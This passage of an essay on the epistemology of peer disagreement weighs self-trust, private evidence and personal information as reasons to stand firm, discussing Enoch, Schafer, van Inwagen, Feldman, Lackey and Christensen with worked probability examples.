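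The Loop Case is a real difficulty for Wedgwood, though he has some room to reply, because it is hard to imagine remembering your reaction of ten minutes ago without also having plenty of evidence that you were then much as you are now. The last step of Mogensen's argument seems weaker, because similarity of faculties may also explain whom you should trust. Allan Gibbard and Richard Foley, whose work he builds on, argue that you should extend self-trust to other people because you have evidence that their minds resemble yours, such as the fact that you learned most of your basic concepts from others. On Foley's version, a deep disagreement is evidence that the resemblance is limited, and so weakens the case for trusting the other person. This would explain why you should trust your reaction of ten minutes ago, and why you need not trust a future self who admires torture. It would also leave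 you freer to keep your view when you disagree with people whose moral intuitions are very unlike yours.

### Enoch on not being a truthometer

In *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010), Enoch uses "truthometer" for a device with a certain probability of tracking the truth, as a thermometer has a certain probability of showing the right temperature. Enoch thinks the equal weight view gets most of its appeal from treating you and your peer as truthometers, like Christensen's two watches. The calculation in which you and a peer are each right 80% of the time treats you both this way.

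Enoch argues that you cannot treat yourself as "just one truthometer among many". Even if you decide to do so, you use your own full judgement to make that decision. You cannot stand back from all of your own beliefs and consult them as one more reading, the way you can stand back and consult two thermometers.

From this position, he thinks, the disagreement itself can count against your peer. In the restaurant, you can reason that the share is $43, so your friend has made a mistake and is probably a little less reliable than you thought. Your reason for thinking she is wrong is a fact about the bill, as you see it. You aren't giving your answer extra weight because it is yours, which would be arbitrary, since she could do the same with hers.

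Conciliationists will object that this is the reasoning Independence forbids. Enoch has to reject Independence, and he does so because he thinks you have no neutral standpoint from which to assess a peer. He has shown that you can't leave your own judgement out of the assessment, but it doesn't follow that your original answer should get any advantage. A judge who has to weigh her own recollection of an accident against another witness's account uses her own judgement to do so, and she may still conclude that the two deserve equal credence.

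Enoch also rejects the right reasons view. On his view you are, among other things, a truthometer, with a record of successes and failures that you can assess as you would anyone's. When a reliable person disagrees with you, that is some sign that you have made a mistake, even if you have read the evidence correctly. This is what he means by taking yourself seriously "but not too seriously". How far you should revise your belief depends on how well justified it was and on what you already had reason to think about such disagreements. He therefore expects that little can be said about peer disagreement in general, and treats it as a case of the old question of how to rely on faculties that may be mistaken.

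### Counting disagreements

Elga's objection about counting disagreements seems to apply directly to Enoch. Take the example in which you and a peer are each right 80% of the time and disagree on 32 questions in every 100. If you gave yourself a 60% chance of being right in each dispute, you would credit yourself with about 19 of the 32 and her with about 13. Adding the 64 questions you both get right, you would put your own record at about 83% and hers at about 77%, without having checked any answers.

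Enoch replies that you have to judge other people's reliability using your own judgement. Much of your evidence about a peer is her track record, and how good that record looks to you depends on what you think the right answers were. If someone keeps telling you things you have good reason to think false, it is not absurd to trust her less.

That is right about many people whose views you find wild, but it applies better to some subjects than to others. You can settle past disputes about restaurant bills with a calculator, and if your friend's record is as good as yours by that test, your own latest answer seems a poor reason to think her less reliable. Ethics and philosophy have no comparable test. Elga lets Ann count Beth's other moral opinions against her when they disagree about abortion but, unlike Enoch, doesn't let Ann count Beth's opinion about abortion as well.

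Karl Schafer uses self-trust to argue that you should regard fewer people as peers. He thinks that if you know nothing special about someone's reliability, your main evidence about it is how often they agree with you. Since they will sometimes disagree with you, you should normally regard them as somewhat less reliable than yourself. In his example, list A gives answers to 100 yes/no questions, and you know that each answer is 95% likely to be right. List B answers the same questions, agreeing with A on 95 and differing on 5. Schafer concludes that B is less reliable than A.

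This is correct if you keep the 95% for every answer on list A. B should then be right on 95% of the 95 shared answers, which is 90.25. On the other five, B is right only where A is wrong, which adds 5% of 5, or 0.25. The total is 90.5.

But suppose the lists make their errors independently, and B is right with probability *q*. The two lists agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), or 0.05 + 0.9*q*. This equals 0.95 only if *q* is 1, so you should expect the lists to agree on exactly 95 questions only if B is perfect and the five differences are A's mistakes. If B were only as good as A, you should expect them to agree on about 90.5 questions.

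| Expected number right | A's 95% left untouched | Independent errors, best fit |
|---|---|---|
| List A, all 100 questions | 95 | 95 |
| List B, 95 shared answers | 90.25 | 95 |
| List B, 5 disputed answers | 0.25 | 5 |
| List B, all 100 questions | 90.5 | 100 |

The chance of exactly five disagreements is about 18% if B is perfect, but only about 0.3% if B is right 90.5% of the time and its errors are independent of A's.

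The right calculation depends on where list B came from. If a careless clerk copied it from A and made five random slips, the slips are no evidence against A's answers, and Schafer is right. If someone worked out the answers independently, each disagreement is a reason to doubt A, and you can no longer be 95% confident in A's disputed answers. A person who has thought a question through for herself is usually more like the second case. Steadfast philosophers and conciliationists disagree about whether you may keep your confidence fixed while using it to grade someone who disagrees with you. Schafer's example assumes that you may, so it cannot settle their dispute.

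### Entitlement without evidence

Fabienne Peter makes a related criticism of Wedgwood, Enoch and Schafer. She accepts that self-trust is basic, because people could hardly form any beliefs if they first needed evidence that their faculties were reliable, and rationality cannot require what nobody can do. But she argues that this only permits you to rely on your faculties without such evidence. It gives you no reason to believe that they are reliable, let alone more reliable than someone else's. You need such a reason before you can use your own answers to judge another person's.

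On her own account, self-trust is a practical stance that involves what Foley called a leap of faith. You are justified in trusting yourself as long as you have no reason to think you have done so too much, and a peer's disagreement can be such a reason. If you sit on a hiring panel and rank one candidate last, then learn that a colleague whose judgement you respect ranked the same candidate first, you should wonder whether your assessment was wrong. She adds that some disagreements matter less, such as a difference between two credences that the evidence equally permits.

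Peter's distinction is a good one, and it counts most against Schafer, whose argument needs a figure for your own reliability. It counts less against Enoch, who can say that when you reason from the share being $43, you are relying on your arithmetic, as Peter allows, and not on any belief about how reliable it is. Peter would have to answer that the disagreement has already put that reliance in question, which conciliationists find obvious and Enoch denies.

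Robert Pasnau accepts much more of the conciliationist case. He grants that, as far as evidence and rationality go, giving both sides equal weight is often right. But he thinks self-trust is valuable in its own right, and that this value sometimes makes it not wrong, all things considered, to give a peer's view significantly less weight than your own. He does not say that you must. According to Mogensen, Pasnau thinks self-trust is especially valuable on moral questions and others central to a person's identity.

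Peter objects that you trust your faculties to get at the truth, so the value of trusting them can't justify doing so when the evidence is that they have failed. A conciliationist could also agree with Pasnau. Loyalty to your own convictions may be admirable, as loyalty to a friend is, but the equal weight view is about how confident your evidence entitles you to be, and Pasnau concedes to the conciliationist on that question.

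Another, more practical worry is that people already tend to trust their own judgement too much, and a rule that lets each of them favour their own side would make this error worse. Defenders can reply that default trust holds only when there is no special reason against it, and that evidence of bias is such a reason. But this evidence applies to nearly everyone, so the exception would cover most disputes. Diego Machuca argues that in real disputes people have limited or inaccurate information about themselves and their opponents, so self-trust can rarely break the symmetry. Wedgwood could still point out that you have to judge the evidence of bias with your own faculties, but people can use those faculties to discover that they are overconfident and correct for it.

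## Evidence and insight that cannot be shared

Both parties to a dispute can appeal to self-trust. You would have a more specific reason to stand firm if you had evidence your peer lacks and you cannot share with her.

Peter van Inwagen's *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996) discusses his disagreement with the philosopher David Lewis about free will. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Lewis disagreed, although he knew and understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. Van Inwagen's "best guess" about why he is entitled to keep his belief is that he has some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked. He reasons that the insight must be incommunicable because he did all he could to communicate it and Lewis was not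 persuaded.

He is sure only that there must be some good explanation, since he refuses to be a sceptic about philosophy. He says much the same about politics, where well-informed people disagree about whether capital punishment deters crime. He then turns to religion and W. K. Clifford's principle that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. If evidence must be the kind you could produce in a courtroom or laboratory, it doesn't support most philosophical and political beliefs, because if it did, people would agree about them far more. But if evidence can include private insight, nobody can be confident that religious believers lack it.

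But this lets almost anyone appeal to insight. Van Inwagen himself doubts that anyone would call both Carnap's and Heidegger's philosophical beliefs justified. Wanting to avoid scepticism also gives him a motive to hope for a good explanation, but it is not a reason to think there is one.

In *We're Right. They're Wrong* (2010), van Inwagen gives everyday examples of evidence that a person cannot put into words. He can sometimes tell that his wife is angry when nobody else can, and mathematicians are often certain of a result before they can prove it. He accepts a form of the uniqueness thesis, so if he and Lewis had the same evidence, one of them was irrational, which he finds incredible. Evidence that cannot be shared would explain how they could disagree and both be rational. Yet able philosophers reject nearly every substantive philosophical thesis he accepts. He would be claiming a superior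 mind if the same "neural quirk" gave him better evidence each time, and remarkable luck if it was a different quirk each time. (If he had an even chance of having the insight in each of 20 independent disputes, his chance of having it in all of them would be about one in a million.) Bögner, Meyer and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Peer Disagreement upon Sufficient Evidence*, read van Inwagen as considering four responses to the problem and finding none satisfactory.

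Robert Kyle Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement: Hume, Kant, and the Current Debate*, replies that you need to claim private evidence only in the rare disputes where both sides have shared everything they can. This makes the coincidence smaller, though Whitaker admits that the answer is not completely satisfying. Other people can also check whether the hunches in van Inwagen's examples are reliable, even if nobody can explain them. His wife can confirm that she was angry, and mathematicians often find the proof later. Nobody has checked philosophical insight about free will, the subject of van Inwagen's dispute with Lewis, in this way.

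### Three things you might be unable to share

"Private evidence" can mean an experience or intuition, a grasp of why an argument works, or knowledge of your own state. Each bears on the steadfast view in a different way.

Suppose you have had a religious experience, or a claim just strikes you as true. If your friend has had nothing similar, she lacks some of your evidence and is not your peer in the usual sense. The disagreement is then not between peers, and you can both be rational because your evidence differs. *Rational Disagreement Defended* (Conee 2010) argues similarly that people who have shared their reasons may still rationally regard their evidence as different, and that this can justify different attitudes. But your friend may still be your peer in the sense of being equally likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists evidence as only one of several factors that affect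 this likelihood, along with ability, background knowledge, bias, attentiveness and time spent on the question. She may make up for the missing evidence in another respect, or have an opposing intuition of her own. Wedgwood and Huemer would say that your own intuition still counts for more with you, but that claim rests on self-trust, not on the evidence being private.

Alvin Plantinga, defending religious belief, points out that a claim may still seem true to you after you have learned of the disagreement and thought it over. In a passage that Whitaker quotes, he describes how a memory that a party was in Novosibirsk, not Cleveland, feels "right, acceptable, and natural". This is a fair description, but the feeling can persist even when you have good reasons to distrust it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and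 the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal after you have measured them, but you should not believe that they are. Plantinga could answer that a ruler settles the matter and a peer's dissent does not. That is true, so dissent may call for less revision than a measurement would. But the claim would probably still seem true to you even if you were mistaken, so the fact that it still does is little evidence that you are right.

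Michael Bergmann makes a fuller case in *Rational Disagreement After Full Disclosure* (2009). He considers two people who know that they are about equally virtuous intellectually and have told each other all the relevant evidence they can think of. He argues that both can rationally go on disagreeing, and that each can think the other may well be rational too. Even a false belief can be internally rational, in Bergmann's terms, if it is a fitting response to the person's own experiences and other mental states. For example, it may strongly seem to a theist that God exists and that atheists are failing to see something, while it strongly seems to an atheist that religious experience is wishful thinking. Each can recognize that the other's belief fits how things seem to the other.

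This is plausible before they discuss their views. Afterwards, each also knows that an equally capable person has the opposite impression, and their beliefs have to fit that knowledge. The theist's impression that atheists are missing something could explain the disagreement, but it is part of the outlook the atheist disputes, so under Independence the theist could not use it. Bergmann's case is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already accepts Independence.

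A grasp of why an argument works is different, because both people may have the argument in front of them. If you have understood it and your friend has not, you could stand firm and still regard her as a peer. But this is close to Kelly's right reasons view, and it faces Cohen's objection that, once a peer disagrees, you may no longer be able to tell understanding the argument from merely feeling that you do. It also fits van Inwagen's example badly, because he says that Lewis understood his arguments perfectly. Lewis must then have lacked the intuition that their premises are true.

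Knowledge of your own state includes knowing that you are not joking and that you checked your sum. It is higher-order evidence, and your friend can lack it while having the same general abilities and the same evidence about the disputed claim as you. But she may not be your peer on this occasion by Elga's definition, because you may have reason to think she is more likely to be mistaken. You can tell her how careful you were, but she has to take your word for it. Knowledge of your own state is the only one of the three that conciliationists can readily accept as a symmetry breaker, because it need not depend on the disputed reasoning.

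### The dean on the quad

Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), objects that your peer has private evidence too. Suppose you and a friend are looking out at a quad. You seem to see the dean standing in the middle of it, and she sees nobody there. You both have good eyesight and know each other to be honest, but neither of you can show the other your visual experience. Before you speak, each of you is justified in believing what you seem to see. Feldman thinks that once you find out you disagree, you should both suspend judgement until you know more.

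He generalizes this with the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". Learning that someone has an insight that supports a claim gives you some evidence for the claim, even though you lack the insight. So you and your friend each have evidence on both sides. To reason, as he puts it, that "gosh darn it, my insight supports P" would be to favour your own insight because it is yours.

Whitaker replies that knowing about an insight is different from having it. Feldman also imagines two detectives, one with evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other with evidence against Righty. He says they should suspend judgement if their evidence is equally good. But when the evidence is private, you can't inspect your peer's, so you know only that it convinced her. Whitaker concludes that your peer's report of an insight need not outweigh the one you have.

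The two bodies of evidence may differ in quality, but either could be the better one. You would need a further reason to think yours is better, such as a better record with insights of this kind, a clearer view of the quad, or signs that your friend is tired or biased. Without one, the best guide to the quality of her evidence is her reliability, which you have already judged equal to your own. If you could discount her evidence because you cannot inspect it, she could discount yours for the same reason.

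Christensen makes a similar point about two arithmetical savants who each just "see" the answer to a problem. If they are equally reliable and see different answers, he thinks both should become less confident. Whitaker disagrees, arguing that a sufficiently vivid answer can justify standing firm. Since the other savant's answer is presumably just as vivid to her, Christensen seems to be right. He applies the same reasoning to van Inwagen, who gives no independent reason to think that Lewis was the one who lacked the insight.

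### The absurd restaurant bill

Conciliationists agree with Kelly that you should keep your answer of $43 if your friend says each share is $450, when the whole bill with the tip is only $215. If Independence forbids you to dismiss her answer just because it conflicts with your own sum, they have to explain why you should keep yours.

Jennifer Lackey's explanation, in *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance* (2010), is that your belief was very highly justified before the disagreement and that you have personal information, meaning things you know better about yourself than about your friend. You know that you are sober and sincere, while she may be joking, drunk or unwell. In another example, Lackey has you eating lunch with two flatmates, Edwin and Estelle. You ask Edwin to pass Estelle the wine, and she says that Edwin isn't here today. Something must be badly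 wrong with one of you, and you can rule out more of the possible explanations for yourself than for her. In the ordinary restaurant case, your answer is less well justified to begin with, and a simple slip by either of you would explain the disagreement. Lackey therefore sides with the steadfast view about some disputes and with conciliationism about others.

Christensen can reach the same verdict in two ways without giving up Independence. The simpler is to point out that a share of a bill cannot exceed the total. Whitaker objects that you are still relying on how obviously wrong your friend's answer of $450 seems, which is part of the disagreement. But someone who had never worked out the shares could see the mistake by comparing $450 with the total, so the check does not rely on your disputed calculation. It would help less if your friend, when challenged, insisted that a share can exceed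 the total, because then you would disagree about that too.

His other explanation covers both this possibility and the case of Edwin's lunch. You know, without relying on your own answer, that sincere and clear-headed people almost never get such simple things wrong. When someone says something so absurd, they are most likely joking or not thinking clearly, and you have better grounds for ruling this out in your own case.

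Some invented figures show how the two parts work together. Suppose a sincere, clear-headed person makes an ordinary slip in a sum like this once in 50 times, but an absurd mistake only once in 100,000. Suppose also that people say false things as a joke once in 1,000 times, and that you know you are not joking. The last row of the table adds, for each of you, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mental lapse that the person affected cannot notice.

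| Dispute | Chance of your being wrong | Chance of her being wrong | Probability that she is the one who is wrong, if exactly one of you is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 0.02 | 0.021 | 51% |
| Absurd bill | 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 99% |
| Absurd bill, with hidden lapses possible | 0.00101 | 0.00201 | 67% |

You have the same personal information in all three rows. It makes almost no difference to the ordinary bill, because honest slips are far more common than jokes. It is nearly decisive about the absurd bill, because honest mistakes there are so rare that a joke is the most likely explanation. In the last row it is much weaker because you, like the pilot who may be short of oxygen, can no longer rule out everything that might be wrong with you. The figures may also explain why Feldman's verdict about the dean can differ from Lackey's about Edwin. Feldman stipulates that the two observers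 know each other to be honest, so neither can blame the disagreement on a joke.

This explanation seems to give conciliationists all they need. Lackey appeals to how well justified your belief is, and Christensen to how rarely people err about such things, but it is hard to find a case where their verdicts differ. You are so well justified in believing that Edwin is at the table partly because people hardly ever get that sort of thing wrong.

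### Real disputes

Few real disputes between well-informed people are like the absurd bill, though some denials of plain fact come close, such as a sober colleague's insistence that your office building has no ground floor. You may also stand firm against someone who believes in astrology or denies that smoking causes lung cancer, but usually for a different reason. That person has probably overlooked or misjudged evidence that you have, and so was not your peer on the question. Van Inwagen makes a similar distinction between astrology, which he thinks nobody can defend, and the disputed questions of politics, where he finds highly intelligent people with the highest intellectual standards on both sides. On those questions, as in philosophy and religion, sincere and clear-headed people make mistakes all the time. So, as with the ordinary bill, knowing that you are sober and sincere does little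 to show who is wrong.

Machuca, in *Disagreement* (2024), extends his doubts about self-trust to personal information, which he thinks can rarely break the symmetry either. He cites psychological research showing that people overestimate their abilities, invent reasons for their judgements after the fact, look for evidence that confirms their existing views, and believe that others are more prone to bias than they are. People's judgements also vary for irrelevant reasons. A teacher may give different grades at different times of day, and a judge may pass a harsher sentence after a favourite basketball team has lost. People also usually know little about their opponents, including how good their opponents' evidence is and how well their opponents' minds are working at the time. Machuca concludes that suspending judgement usually seems the appropriate response.

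This research hardly affects your knowledge of whether you are joking, so it does not undermine Lackey's clearest cases. It is more of a problem for someone who stands firm about abortion or free will because she feels sure that she has been careful and fair, since people judge their own care and fairness badly. A steadfast philosopher could reply that if you know so little about your opponent, you also have little reason to regard her as your equal. But you would need some reason to think that she is less reliable than you are, and ignorance about both of you does not give you one.
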